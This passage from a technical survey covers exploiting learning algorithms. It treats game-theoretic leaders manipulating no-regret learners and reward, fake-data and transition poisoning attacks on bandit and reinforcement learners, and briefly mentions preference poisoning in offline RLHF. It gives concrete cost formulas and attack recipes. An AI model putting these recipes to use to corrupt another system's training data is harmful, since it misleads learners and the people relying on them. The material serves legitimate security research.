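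Assos, Dagan and Rajaraman (2025), in *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners*, removed both limitations. They proved that, against exponential weights, no method that runs in time polynomial in T can always get within cT of the best plan's total, for some fixed c > 0. In the worst case, then, the leader's average shortfall per round doesn't shrink to zero as the game gets longer. Like all the hardness results here, this one assumes that P ≠ NP, meaning that no polynomial-time method solves NP-hard problems. The proof uses a version of the travelling salesman problem in which every distance is 1 or 2. The result holds even when the number of actions grows only as a tiny power of T, and when the learner updates very slowly.

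That left open whether some other learning rule might be easier to plan against, and whether the leader might do better with lotteries, since Assos, Dagan and Rajaraman had considered only plans that name one action per round. Lotteries could plausibly help, because they are what allows linear programming to find the best one-shot commitment. In *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners*, Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026) show that the same kind of loss is unavoidable against every deterministic rule for setting the learner's probabilities that is mean-based with a γ that shrinks fast enough. This covers exponential weights and several other forms of follow-the-regularised-leader, under conditions on their learning rates. The result holds even if the leader may use lotteries and is compared only with the best plan that doesn't use them.

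Their proof repeats the trick from the two-by-three game many times. It starts from a network of N points, some of them linked. The leader has one set-up move and, for each point, an "activate" move and a "harvest" move. The learner has a neutral action that always pays 0, a "reward" action for each point, and an "alarm" action for each point and each link. The leader earns 1 only when it harvests a point while the learner plays that point's reward action.

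Suppose the leader begins with 100N rounds of set-up, which lower every reward action's total to −100 and every alarm's to −150. The leader then activates one point for 150 rounds. This raises the total of that point's reward action to 50, and the totals of its alarm and the alarms on its links to 0. For the next 50 rounds the leader harvests, earning close to 1 per round while the reward action's total falls back to 0. It can then move on to another point. But if the new point is linked to the old one, activating it raises the alarm on that link to 150, above the new reward action's 50, so the learner plays the alarm and the leader gets nothing.

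The leader's earnings therefore depend on how large an independent set it can find, meaning a set of points with no links between them. The leader can use lotteries to spread its effort over many points at once, but Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis show how to extract an independent set from its running counts even then, and they bound its earnings by the size of that set. A good enough planner could therefore distinguish networks with large independent sets from networks with only small ones, a problem Dinur and Safra had already proved NP-hard. The bounds in the proof imply that no fast method can guarantee even 30% of the best plan's earnings in every game of this kind.

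### Why zero-sum games are easier

In a zero-sum game, the leader has much less to gain from planning. Over T rounds it earns at most TV plus the learner's regret, where V is the value of the game, so even a perfect plan cannot beat V by a fixed amount per round against a no-regret learner. The leader can come close to this limit without looking ahead or randomising. If it plays the best reply to the learner's current probabilities in each round, it earns at least V every time. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis point out that the resulting total is within the learner's total regret of what the best possible plan would earn.

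The remaining gain can still matter over a limited number of rounds. Assos, Dagan and Daskalakis calculate it for replicator dynamics, the continuous-time version of exponential weights. The leader's best plan in that setting is to play the same lottery throughout, which earns at most ln(m)/η more than TV when the learner has m actions and learning rate η. With three actions and η = 0.01, that is about 110 points, or 0.011 per round over 10,000 rounds. When the learner updates once per round instead of continuously, the best plan can earn up to ηT/2 more, or another 50 points in this example.

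These two amounts have different causes. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026), in *No Coin Left Behind*, call them passive and active surplus and find both throughout the follow-the-regularised-leader family. Passive surplus arises because a learner starts by spreading its play over all its actions and takes time to drop the bad ones. The leader collects this surplus just by playing its safest lottery.

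The leader gains active surplus because the learner reacts one round late. In matching pennies, each player shows Heads or Tails, and the leader wins 1 if the two differ. If the leader plays Heads, a learner trying to match will play Heads in the next round with probability about 1/2 + η/4, so the leader plays Tails and wins with that probability. The learner's totals for Heads and Tails are then level again, and the leader can repeat the two moves. With η = 0.01, this earns the leader about 12.5 points over 10,000 rounds beyond the 5,000 it would otherwise expect. A lower learning rate reduces the active surplus but increases the passive surplus. The learner best limits the total with a learning rate of about 1/√T, which holds the leader's extra earnings over T rounds to order √T.

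### Does hardness protect the learner?

Outside zero-sum games, the difficulty of finding the leader's best plan gives learners little protection, because a leader can profit from a plan that is far from the best. The plan in the two-by-three game has a single switch and is simple enough to work out by hand, and it succeeds against every mean-based learner once the game is long enough.

Even in the games built to prove hardness, some gains over the Stackelberg value are easy to find. With 100 points in the network, the Stackelberg value V of the activate-and-harvest game is 1/204, which is also what the leader averages if it sets up, activates and harvests just one point. If it can find four points with no links between them, it can average about 1/54, nearly four times as much. A computer can search for four such points by checking all of the roughly 3.9 million groups of four. Finding the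 largest independent set is hard, but the leader doesn't need to find it to beat V.

These games are also artificial, because the number of actions grows with the length of the game and the proof depends on exact payoffs. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis leave open whether adding a little random noise to the payoffs would make good plans easy to compute, and how hard it is to plan against projected gradient ascent. Assos, Dagan and Rajaraman list several cases with known efficient methods, including games with two actions per player, learners with a short memory, and certain auctions and contracts.

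Not knowing the learner's payoffs can be a more serious obstacle for the leader. All the plans above require this knowledge, and gaining it through play can be very slow. Ananthakrishnan, Dagan and Yang (2025), in *Learning Local Stackelberg Equilibria from Repeated Interactions with a Learning Agent*, consider a leader who faces fictitious play and tries to find a commitment that no small change would improve by much. In some games, the leader needs at least e^(C/ε) rounds in expectation, where ε is the accuracy it wants and C is a constant.

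The delay has the same cause as the profit in the two-by-three game. To find out how the learner responds to a new lottery, the leader has to play it long enough to outweigh everything the learner has already seen. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis cite a related result by Brown, Schneider and Vodrahalli that in some games a leader needs exponentially many rounds to learn its best commitment against a mean-based learner, but only polynomially many against a no-swap-regret learner. So a mean-based learner is easier to exploit if the leader already knows the learner's payoffs, but can be much harder to learn about if the leader doesn't.

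## How can a learner's exploration be used against it?

Many learners see only the payoff of the action they took. A website that shows each visitor one article learns only whether the visitor clicked on that article. Learning from such feedback is called the multi-armed bandit problem, after a gambler who can find out which slot machine in a row pays best only by playing them. Testing a poor action slightly lowers the learner's payoff each time, but a learner that tests too little may settle on the wrong action.

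The upper confidence bound rule, or UCB, deals with this by giving uncertain actions a bonus. It tries every action once, and from then on it takes the action with the highest index

m_b + c√(ln t / N_b)

where m_b is the average payoff from action b so far, N_b is the number of times the learner has taken it, t is the round and c sets the size of the bonus. Suppose c is 0.3, and after 100 rounds the learner has taken action A 90 times for an average of 0.60 and action B 10 times for an average of 0.50. In round 101, A's index is 0.60 + 0.07 = 0.67 and B's is 0.50 + 0.20 = 0.70, so the learner takes B. An action's bonus shrinks when the learner takes it and creeps up while the learner ignores it. If average payoffs stay fixed, UCB takes each inferior action a number of times that grows only like log T.

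That guarantee does not cover an opponent who reacts to the learner. UCB is also deterministic, so anyone who knows c and the learner's records can predict its next action.

### An editor who changes the rewards

*Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Jun, Ma and colleagues, 2018) places an attacker between the environment and the learner. The attacker sees each action and its reward, and can alter the reward before the learner records it. It wants the learner to take a target action almost always. It leaves the target action's rewards unchanged. When the learner takes any other action, the attacker lowers the reward just enough to bring that action's average below the target's by a chosen gap, Δ₀, plus an allowance for noise.

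The learner won't return to that action until the action's bonus has grown to about Δ₀. In this version of UCB, c is 3σ, where σ measures the noise in the rewards, so the learner takes each non-target action at most 2 + (9σ²/Δ₀²) ln T times. The editor alters rewards only in those rounds, so it needs to alter few rewards if the learner quickly gives up on bad actions.

Suppose there are two actions with average rewards of 1 and 0, the target is the worse one, and σ and Δ₀ are both 0.1. By Jun and colleagues' bound, with 95% confidence, edits totalling about 113 are enough for 10,000 rounds, and about 188 for 10 million. In one of their simulations with 10 million rounds, the learner chose the target in all but 2 rounds under attack, compared with 156 rounds without the attack.

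An editor who knows T can succeed with even less total change to the rewards. In *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on UCB Bandits*, Zuo (2020) describes an attack that alters each non-target action's reward only once, the first time the learner tries it. The edit lowers the reward so far that the bonus can't make up the difference before the game ends. In the example, this takes a single edit of about 2.2, plus an allowance for noise. The total change grows like √(log T), and Zuo proves that no attack on UCB can succeed with much less.

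The editor doesn't have to know which algorithm the learner runs. Liu and Shroff (2019), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, estimate how much better each action is than the target and subtract slightly more than that from the action's reward whenever the learner takes it. The learner then faces what looks like an ordinary bandit problem in which the target is best, so any algorithm with logarithmic regret will learn to choose the target. The total change to the rewards is again of order log T, although in their simulations against UCB it was much larger than with Jun and colleagues' tailored attack. Ma and Zhou (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits*, extend the result to every no-regret bandit algorithm, with a total change that grows more slowly than T.

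*Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2024) gives algorithms that tolerate a limited total of altered rewards. Liu and Shroff's conclusion that no good bandit algorithm can withstand such an editor is therefore too strong when the editor's budget is small.

### Praising the target costs more than discrediting the rest

An editor could raise the target's rewards instead. Jun and colleagues point out that the total change to the rewards would then be proportional to T, because the learner takes the target in nearly every round and each genuine reward lowers the average again.

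*The Intrinsic Robustness of Stochastic Bandits to Strategic Manipulation* (Feng, Parkes and Xu, 2019) studies this weaker kind of attacker, such as a restaurant that offers discounts to improve its own ratings but can't change other restaurants' ratings. If the restaurant's true quality is Δ below the best and its total budget is B, UCB chooses it at most about 3B/Δ times in T rounds, or on the order of log T times if that is larger. With Δ = 0.1 and B = 1,000, the limit is about 30,000 times, whether the game lasts a million rounds or a billion. The restaurant's best strategy is to spend its whole budget the first time UCB picks it.

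Real attackers can rarely overwrite other people's ratings, but they can add fake ones. *Practical Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits via Fake Data Injection* (Zeng, He and colleagues, 2025) shows that once an action's average is far enough below the target's, UCB does not try that action again until about round e^(Nδ²). Here N is the number of records UCB has for the action, and δ is the size of the gap in units of 3σ. With δ = 0.2, 100 records keep UCB away only until round 55, but 400 keep it away for nearly 9 million rounds. In a test on film ratings, the attack made UCB recommend the least popular of ten films in 99.68% of a million rounds. The same number of fake ratings added at random times did so in 0.02%.

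Discrediting the alternatives is not enough when the target's own average is close to the lowest possible rating, because the others can't be pushed below it. Zeng, Poon and colleagues (2026) study this case in *Beyond Reward Suppression*, with an attacker who can add fake ratings only before the system goes live. The attack that needs the fewest fake ratings uses about two thirds of them to praise the target, and the total number needed grows roughly like T^(2/3) instead of log T.

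### A leader who edits nothing

Kocabay, Yalçın and Akkuş (2026), in *Optimism as a Vulnerability*, ask whether a leader in a repeated game can exploit a follower's use of UCB through the leader's own moves. In the "honeypot" phase, the leader plays a strategy that gives the follower a high reward for a target action, which raises that action's average reward. In the "trap" phase, the leader switches to a strategy that benefits the leader as long as the follower keeps choosing the target action, even though another action would now be better for the follower. When the follower switches to another action, the leader returns to its Stackelberg strategy.

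If the honeypot lasts τ rounds and the trap q rounds, their condition for profit is

q(L − V) > τ(V − H)

where V is the Stackelberg value, L is the leader's payoff per round in the trap and H is its lowest payoff per round in the honeypot. The left side is what the trap earns above V and the right side is the most that the honeypot can cost. The condition also assumes that the leader earns V per round after it goes back, which a UCB follower doesn't guarantee.

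Their experiments compare this plan with a leader who plays the Stackelberg strategy throughout.

| Game | Two-phase leader | Stackelberg leader | Difference | Rounds in trap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random 10×10 games | 2,107 | 9,897 | −7,789 | 2 |
| Security games | 3,058 | 3,048 | +10 | 2 |
| Constructed game, leader never goes back | 4,950 | 95,009 | −90,059 | 3,526 |
| Constructed game, leader goes back | 150,188 | 95,009 | +55,179 | 3,526 |
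| Same, but follower tests for change | 94,482 | 95,009 | −527 | 3 |

The first two rows are averages over 20 runs of 20,000 rounds, and the constructed game lasts 200,000 rounds. In the random and security games, the follower left the trap after two rounds. Payoffs are at most 1 per round, so two rounds in the trap can't account for the gain of 10 in the security games.

The gain of 55,179 looks impressive, but it comes from a weak baseline. These are the payoffs of the constructed game, with the leader's first:

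| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Bait | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Take | 1, 0.45 | 0, 0.55 |

The leader's best commitment is to play Bait with probability 1/11, which makes Left and Right equally good for the follower. If the follower chooses Left, the leader earns 10/11 per round, or about 181,800 over the game. The two-phase leader earned less than that. The baseline earned about half of it because UCB doesn't consistently break the tie in the leader's favour, and it chose Left in about 52% of rounds. A leader who played Bait 11% of the time, slightly more than 1/11, would earn about 177,000 without a trap.

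The trap itself brought in only 3,526 points. The leader gained almost all of its lead over the baseline after returning to its Stackelberg strategy, when Left's inflated average broke the tie and the follower chose Left about 83% of the time.

### When does a short honeypot buy a long trap?

Kocabay and colleagues note that the plan would be very profitable if a honeypot of about √(T ln T) rounds could produce a trap whose length is proportional to T. This is hard to achieve because Left's average falls with each payoff of 0.45 during the trap, and Right's bonus keeps rising. In the constructed game, c is 0.2 and the follower has tried Right once, for a payoff of 0, so Right's index is 0.2√(ln t). The trap ends when Left's index falls to that level.

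| Rounds of honeypot | Rounds of trap | Trap rounds per honeypot round | Gain over the Stackelberg value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 389 | 39 | +24 |
| 100 | 864 | 8.6 | −14 |
| 1,000 | 3,526 | 3.5 | −590 |
| 10,000 | 19,310 | 1.9 | −7,300 |

The leader needs about ten trap rounds for each honeypot round to break even, so it benefits only from very short honeypots, and even then it gains almost nothing. The 1,000-round honeypot in the experiment does not meet the paper's own condition.

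In a trap much longer than the honeypot, Left's average approaches 0.45, however generous the leader was at the start. The follower then stays with Left only while Right's index is below about 0.45. If it has tried Right once and received 0, it stays until about round 160. With two such tries it stays until about round 25,000, and with three until about round 3.9 million. The same exponential growth makes fake bad ratings effective. A short opening phase can therefore set up a very long trap if it gives the follower a few bad experiences with the alternatives. The honeypot hinders this, because a follower earning 1 from Left has no reason to try Right again.

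The leader can do better by dropping the honeypot. The plan already assumes that the leader knows the follower's records, so the leader can predict each move. It plays Take whenever the follower is about to choose Left and Bait whenever the follower is about to choose Right. The follower tries Right at the start, around round 300 and around round 29,500, gets 0 each time, and doesn't try it again before the game ends. The leader earns 199,997, well above the 181,800 that the Stackelberg value would give. Playing Bait in those rounds doesn't reduce the leader's payoff, since it gets 0 when the follower chooses Right, whichever row it plays.

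The earlier limit for no-regret learners with two actions doesn't apply here, because UCB is not a no-regret learner when its opponent reacts to it. UCB gets about 0.45 per round, while always choosing Right would have given it about 0.55 against the same moves.

### What each attacker needs

| | Outside editor | Leader who only plays |
|---|---|---|
| Must know | The learner's action and reward in each round, and how noisy rewards are | Both players' payoffs, the follower's records and c |
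| Must control | The rewards the learner records | Its own moves |
| Pays | Edits that total about log T, or √(log T) against UCB | Whatever it gives up to shape the follower's records |
| Is stuck when | Valid rewards can't go low enough | No move makes the alternatives look bad |

The editor can attack almost any bandit problem, but it needs access to the learner's data. The leader doesn't need that access, and an auditor would find nothing false in the follower's records. But the leader's attack depends on the game's payoffs, and the constructed game is unusually favorable to the leader because Bait makes Right worthless to the follower.

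### Testing for change

The follower that tested for change escaped the trap after three rounds. It detected that Left's payoff had dropped from 1 to 0.45, discarded its records and started again.

*Detection Augmented Bandit Procedures for Piecewise Stationary MABs* (Huang, Gerogiannis and colleagues, 2025) shows how to add a test for changes in payoffs to any standard bandit algorithm. The test compares an action's average payoff before and after each point where a change might have occurred, and the learner resets if any difference is too large to be noise. The learner also has to try every action on a schedule, because UCB takes actions that look bad so rarely that it could miss an improvement in one of them. If the environment changes N times, the learner's worst-case regret is about √N times what it would be with no changes.

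The test needs enough data from before and after a change to detect it. *Detection Augmented Learning In Non-Stationary Bandit Environments* (Gerogiannis, Huang and colleagues, 2026) puts the requirement at about log T observations, and more when the change is small compared with the noise. A leader could therefore try to lower the target's payoff in small steps, or switch again before the test has enough data.

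The plan without a honeypot is harder to detect because the follower always sees Left yield 0.45 and Right yield 0. Scheduled tests of Right don't help if the leader knows the schedule, since it can play Bait in exactly those rounds. The follower would have to choose its test rounds at random and keep them secret. Then, if the leader played Take most of the time, Right would yield 0.55 in most tests, and the follower would learn that Right is better.

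## How can an attacker force a chosen policy by editing rewards or transitions?

To attack a bandit learner, an attacker only has to make the target action look better than the others. In an MDP, actions also affect which state comes next, so an attacker who wants to force a whole policy has to account for how an edit in one state can change which action looks best in another.

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control*, posed the problem for a learner that works from recorded data. Each record holds a state, an action, a reward and the next state. The learner estimates the MDP from the records and computes the best policy for its estimate, and the attacker changes the rewards before the learner reads them. In their smallest example, which has two states and a discount factor of 0.9, staying put gives a reward of 1 and moving to the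 other state gives 0. The attacker wants the learner to move every time, with a margin of 1. The attack with the smallest sum of squared changes swaps the rewards, so the records show 1 for moving and 0 for staying. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) studies attackers who edit records of human preferences.

Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues (2020), in *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning*, the conference version of their longer paper, let the attacker edit transitions as well and let the learner gather its experience during the attack. The attacker knows the original MDP but not the learner's algorithm. It wants the target policy π† to beat every other policy by a margin ε in average reward per step. For reward edits, the cost is

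Cost = ( Σ |R̂(s,a) − R(s,a)|^p )^(1/p)

where R is the original reward, R̂ is the poisoned one, and the sum runs over all states s and actions a. With p = 1 this is the sum of all the changes. As p grows, the largest change dominates, and at p = ∞ it is the only one that counts. Studies of offline agents, which plan in a finished environment, usually measure the largest change. Against an online agent, which learns step by step, the attacker pays for each edit it makes along the way, so the running total matters more.

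### Checking one state at a time

The margin condition gives one inequality for each rival policy. Rakhsha and colleagues prove that the attacker only needs to check the target's neighbours, the policies that differ from it in a single state. In the earlier example with 20 states and 5 actions, the attacker checks 80 policies instead of about 95 trillion.

This works because the target's strongest rival is always a neighbour. In an MDP, a policy that no one-state change can improve is optimal, so a target that beats all its neighbours is the best policy overall. If a rival differs from the target in several states, there is at least one where switching to the target's action will not lower the rival's score. Repeating this switch produces a neighbour of the target that scores at least as well as the original rival, so a target that beats that neighbour by ε also beats the rival by ε.

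### How large must the edit be?

In an example with one state and two actions, action A has a reward of 1.0 and action B, the target, has a reward of 0.4. To make B better than A by a margin of 0.1, the attacker has to change the difference between their rewards by 0.7. It can lower A's reward by 0.35 and raise B's by 0.35, which gives 0.65 and 0.75. Or it can leave B's reward alone and cut A's to 0.3. The changes add up to 0.7 either way, but the largest single change is 0.35 in the first attack and 0.7 in the second.

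In a larger MDP, an attacker who leaves the target's rewards alone has to cut the reward for each other action a in state s by

χ(s,a) = [ρ(neighbour) − ρ(π†) + ε] / μ(s)

or by nothing if this is negative. Here ρ is the average reward per step in the original MDP. The neighbour is the policy that takes a in state s and otherwise follows the target, and μ(s) is the share of its time that it spends in s. An action in a rarely visited state needs a large cut because the cut only takes effect during those visits. If the neighbour scores 0.1 more than the target, the margin is 0.1 and the neighbour spends a quarter of its time in s, the cut is 0.2/0.25 = 0.8.

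These cuts always work, so their combined size is an upper bound on the size of the smallest successful attack. Rakhsha and colleagues prove a lower bound of α/2 times the largest χ. The factor α measures how much the next states of different actions overlap. It is 1 if every action leads to the same next states with the same probabilities, and 0 if some pair of actions has no next state in common.

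The factor α/2 comes from how far reward changes of at most x can shift the comparison between the target action and its rival. The attacker can raise the target action's reward by x and lower its rival's by x, which immediately shifts the comparison by 2x. If the two actions lead to different states, the attacker can also raise rewards in one and lower them in the other, and the effect builds up until the two paths merge. The total shift is at most 2x/α, so x must be at least αχ/2. In the one-state example, α is 1 and χ is 0.7, so the bounds are 0.35 and 0.7, which are the largest changes in the two attacks. With less overlap, the bounds are further apart because small edits spread over many steps may replace one large cut.

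### Why good learners are cheap to mislead

Changing both rewards is the better attack on an offline planner if the attacker wants to keep the largest change small. Against an online learner, this attack changes the received reward by 0.35 in every round, even when the learner plays B, as the attacker wants. Cutting only A's reward changes the received reward by 0.7 when the learner plays A and leaves it unchanged when the learner plays B.

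A no-regret learner will rarely play A. In the poisoned game, each play of A earns 0.1 less than playing B would, so a learner whose total regret is at most R plays A at most 10R times in expectation. In the table, R is assumed to be 2√T after T rounds.

| Attack | A appears to pay | B appears to pay | Total cost, 10,000 rounds | Total cost, 1 million rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move both | 0.65 | 0.75 | 3,500 | 350,000 |
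| Cut A to 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | at most 1,400 | at most 14,000 |
| Cut A to 0 | 0 | 0.4 | at most 500 | at most 5,000 |

When the attacker cuts A to 0.3, the average cost per round falls towards zero as the game gets longer, from at most 0.14 to at most 0.014 and then lower still. The learner loses 0.6 of real reward in almost every round, but its regret guarantee still holds because it applies to the rewards the learner sees.

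The last row shows that larger cuts can add up to a smaller total change, because the learner stops choosing A sooner. Against an offline planner, a wider margin can only increase the total change.

Misleading a slower learner takes a larger total change to its rewards. If the learner's total regret could reach 2T^(3/4), it might play A up to 632,000 times in a million rounds. Cutting A's reward to 0.3 could then require changes totaling up to 443,000, more than moving both rewards would.

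The general result in Rakhsha and colleagues has the same form. The expected number of steps on which the learner departs from the target is at most

(μ_max/ε) × (expected regret + 2v)

where μ_max is the largest share of time that any neighbour spends in the state where it differs from the target. The constant v allows for the learner starting or finishing in an unusually good or bad state. Multiplying this number by the largest cut bounds the attacker's total cost.

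To keep the delivery robot working at the depot with a margin of 1, the attacker can add 0.9 to the reward for depot work in every round. If it leaves that reward unchanged, it has to record a penalty of 9 for each trip to the market. The penalty is ten times as large as the bonus, but a robot that learns well will soon stop making those trips, so the attacker will rarely have to apply it.

### Editing where actions lead

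An attacker who cannot change the rewards may still be able to change which states actions lead to. The method of Rakhsha and colleagues ranks states by how well the target policy does from each of them. When the learner departs from the target policy, the attacker shifts some probability away from the best next states and towards the worst one.

An attacker that can edit both rewards and transitions can compare the effort each takes. Suppose a unit of reward change takes effort C_r and a unit of transition change takes effort C_p. Moving probability m from state k to the worst state takes effort 2mC_p, because one probability falls by m and another rises by m. This lowers the action's value by mγ(V_k − V_worst), where γ is the discount factor and V is a state's value under the target policy. Lowering the action's value by the same amount through its reward takes effort C_r mγ(V_k − V_worst).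 Changing the transitions therefore takes less effort when γ(V_k − V_worst) is greater than 2C_p/C_r. In the paper's simulations, where C_r = 3, C_p = 1 and γ = 0.99, this holds when V_k − V_worst is more than about 0.67.

Editing only the transitions can fail. If every action in every state gives the same reward, all policies have the same value under any transitions, so no edit can make the target policy strictly better than the others.

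Rakhsha and colleagues tested the limits of these attacks on a chain of four states. Two states pay 0.5, one pays −0.5, and the researchers varied the fourth state's reward from −5 to 5. The learner can go left or right, and its move succeeds 90% of the time; otherwise the next state is random. The target policy is to go right in every state. Reward attacks succeeded at every margin from 0 to 1, but attacks on transitions alone became impossible at margins above 0.85, or above 0.75 in the discounted version.

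Two actions in this chain may have only the random 10% of their moves in common, so α is 0.1 and the bounds on the largest reward change differ by a factor of 20. The simulations suggest that this gap matters in practice, since attacks that could also edit the target's own rewards or transitions often had a much smaller maximum change than attacks that did not. Attacks on both rewards and transitions could also require much smaller changes than attacks on only one of them, in the chain and in a nine-state navigation task.

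These savings take more computing. For a chain of 100 states, Rakhsha and colleagues needed about 273 seconds to find an unrestricted joint attack, and 1.3 seconds to find one that left the target policy's rewards and transitions unchanged. Changing the target policy's transitions also changes how often it visits each state, and the problem is no longer convex, so a solver can get stuck at a solution that isn't the best. If the target policy's rewards and transitions stay fixed, the problem is convex and splits into a small separate problem for each alternative action in each state.

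The restricted attack was clearly better against online learners. The experiments averaged 20 runs against UCRL, an optimistic no-regret learner, with a margin of 0.1 and a reward of −2.5 in the last state. The share of steps off target and the average attack cost both kept falling under the restricted attack. The unrestricted attack also forced the target policy, but its total cost grew in proportion to time.

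A repeat of the test used Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the return from each action in each state. This learner explored at a constant rate of 0.001, so it never stopped trying other actions. As a result, the attacker's average cost levelled off above zero, slightly higher than with the previous learner, but the Q-learner still followed the target policy almost all the time.

### When rewards have limits

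An attacker can force any target policy if there are no limits on the rewards. Ma and colleagues give a method that works in every discounted MDP. The attacker records a reward of (1 − γ)ε for each target action and −γε for every other action. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 1, these are 0.1 and −0.9. Following the target policy then has a return of 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1 from every state, while departing from it once has a return of −0.9 + 0.9 × 1 = 0. The method doesn't depend on the transitions, but it can change the rewards far more than necessary because it overwrites every one.

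Their optimised attacks changed much less. In one test, a simulated vehicle learned to drive from 400 records, and the attacker wanted it to stop at a different place. The vehicle learned the target policy with a typical change to a reward of about 0.04, compared with a typical reward magnitude of about 5.6.

Real rewards often do have limits. A film rating cannot fall below one star. Rangi, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Limits of Poisoning Attacks in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, show that reward attacks can then fail. They assume that recorded rewards have to stay between 0 and 1, and that the attacker leaves the rewards of target actions alone in order to keep its total cost low. Their example has two states and episodes of two steps:

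| | Stay | Move |
|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 0.25 | 1 |
| State 2 | 0.6 | 1 |

The attacker wants the learner to always stay. A learner that starts in state 1 and stays twice gets 0.5. The attacker can cut the move's reward to 0, but a learner that moves first and then stays in state 2 still collects 0.6 for staying. Moving first therefore earns 0.1 more, and the attacker has no permitted edit left.

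The attacker could get round this obstacle by raising the reward for staying in state 1 to 0.35, but it would then have to alter the reward by 0.1 on every step the learner spends there. If every episode starts in state 1, the attacker can make fewer changes. The target policy then never visits state 2, so the attacker can lower the reward for staying there and alter rewards only when the learner deviates from the policy. Rangi and colleagues rule this out by protecting the target action in every state, which is stricter than necessary to keep the total change small. If some episodes start in state 2, the obstacle remains.

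One solution is for the attacker to change the learner's actions as well as its rewards. Whenever the learner tries to move, the attacker makes it stay and records a reward of 0. The learner stops trying to move because doing so leaves it in place with no reward. Changing only the action wouldn't be enough, because an attempted move would then earn the same reward as staying.

The combined attack works against any learner whose regret grows like √T, and both the reward changes and the number of changed actions grow at about that rate. Rangi and colleagues also show that no attack can succeed against every such learner with much less corruption. An existing robust algorithm keeps its regret within about √T + C² when the total corruption is C, so an attack whose total corruption grows more slowly than √T cannot control it.

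### A test for whether an attack is possible

A separate reward for each state-action pair is practical only in small environments. In larger ones, learners often describe each pair by a list of d features, written φ(s,a). In a linear MDP, the rewards and transition probabilities are linear functions of these features. Editing one action's reward then also affects what the learner expects from actions with similar features.

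Suppose a shop's pricing program chooses between a low, a middle and a high price, and models profit as a straight line in price. Its profit estimate for the middle price is always halfway between its estimates for the other two, so no edit, however large, can make the middle price look strictly best.

Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Poison Rewards?*, give a general test. The attacker looks for new reward parameters θ† to replace the true parameters θ:

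maximise ε
subject to Q†(s, π†(s)) ≥ Q†(s, a) + ε for every other action a,
φ(s, π†(s)) · θ† = φ(s, π†(s)) · θ,
‖θ†‖ ≤ √d.

The first two conditions apply at each step of an episode, in every state that the target policy can visit at that step. Q† is the return from an action when rewards follow θ†. The second condition keeps the target policy's rewards unchanged, and the third limits the size of the new parameters.

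A target policy is attackable if the attacker can force it on any no-regret learner in all but a vanishing share of episodes, with an average cost that goes to zero. This is provably possible exactly when the largest possible ε is above zero. When the learner leaves the target policy, the attacker records the reward given by θ†. Otherwise it does nothing.

If the largest ε is negative, the proof shows that at least one standard learner, LSVI-UCB, resists every such low-cost attack. Other learners may be easier to control.

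In the two-state example of Rangi and colleagues, if poisoned rewards must lie between 0 and 1, the test gives ε = −0.1, meaning that staying falls short by 0.1. If the limit on θ† were the only constraint, the attacker could use negative rewards here and would succeed.

To try the test on less artificial problems, Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues used a method that learns linear features for three simulated control tasks. The attacker's goals were to make a two-legged robot run backwards, a car drive up the wrong hill, and a pendulum stay out sideways. The learned features vary from run to run, so the test could classify the same task as vulnerable in one run and robust in another. They collected 100 cases of each kind and ran each attack for up to 20,000 episodes.

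| Task | Predicted vulnerable: learner adopted the target | Predicted robust: learner did not adopt it |
|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah | 100% | 91% |
| MountainCar | 98% | 88% |
| Pendulum | 97% | 93% |

The test is a good predictor, though up to 12% of the attacks on cases it labeled robust succeeded. A robust result reflects the learned features more than the task, so a designer couldn't conclude from it that the robot is safe. Another training run might produce features that an attacker can exploit. The paper also notes that its guarantee may not carry over to the original environment.

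### Attackers who don't know the environment

Most of these attacks require the attacker to know the rewards and transitions. In *Reward Poisoning in Reinforcement Learning*, Rakhsha, Zhang and colleagues (2021) design an attack called U2 for an attacker who starts with no knowledge of the environment or the learning algorithm. They give the example of a seller who posts fake reviews on a shopping platform and usually knows little about the market or the ranking algorithm. U2 applies when L learners use the same environment one after another, for T steps each.

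U2 uses the first learners to explore. Whatever they do, it gives them a reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability. All actions are then equally good, but a learner can only find this out by trying each one many times. A learner that skipped an action would do badly in a nearly identical environment where that action was best, which its performance guarantee rules out. So the learners visit every state and try every action, while the attacker records the true rewards and transitions.

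The attacker then computes reward cuts large enough for every environment that fits its data. In the one-state example, suppose it has narrowed A's reward to between 0.95 and 1.05 and B's to between 0.35 and 0.45. To guarantee a margin of 0.1, it must cut A's reward by 1.05 − 0.35 + 0.1 = 0.8, compared with 0.7 if it knew the rewards exactly.

An attacker that doesn't know the environment therefore gives up the learners it uses for exploration and makes larger edits to the rest. Rakhsha and colleagues let the attacker choose m, the largest excess it will accept on each edit. Halving m requires roughly four times as much data, and so more exploration. The number of learners needed for exploration grows only like log L, where L is the total number of learners, so their share goes to zero as L grows, but this doesn't help an attacker who faces only one learner.

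Rangi and colleagues solve the single-learner case when rewards are unbounded. Their attacker doesn't learn the transitions. Whenever the learner departs from the target policy, the attacker assumes that the chosen action leads to the best possible future and the target action to the worst, and it sets the reward low enough to make up the difference. In their two-state example, an attacker who knew the average rewards but not the transitions would set the reward for moving in the first step to −0.6, using a margin of 0.1. If it also knew that moving leads to state 2, −0.2 would be enough. These larger edits multiply the total amount of editing by only about √(log T).

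Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues also describe an attack for unknown linear MDPs. For about the first √T episodes, the attacker gives the learner rewards that steer it to the target policy, and uses what it observes to estimate how large a penalty each alternative needs. It then switches to mostly true rewards for target actions and penalties for the rest. The guarantee holds only for certain optimistic learners, and only if the checks made during the attack succeed. If the checks fail, the target may still be attackable by other means.

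| Attack | What the attacker knows at the start | Learners | Growth of total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rakhsha and colleagues, 2020 | Rewards and transitions | One | √T |
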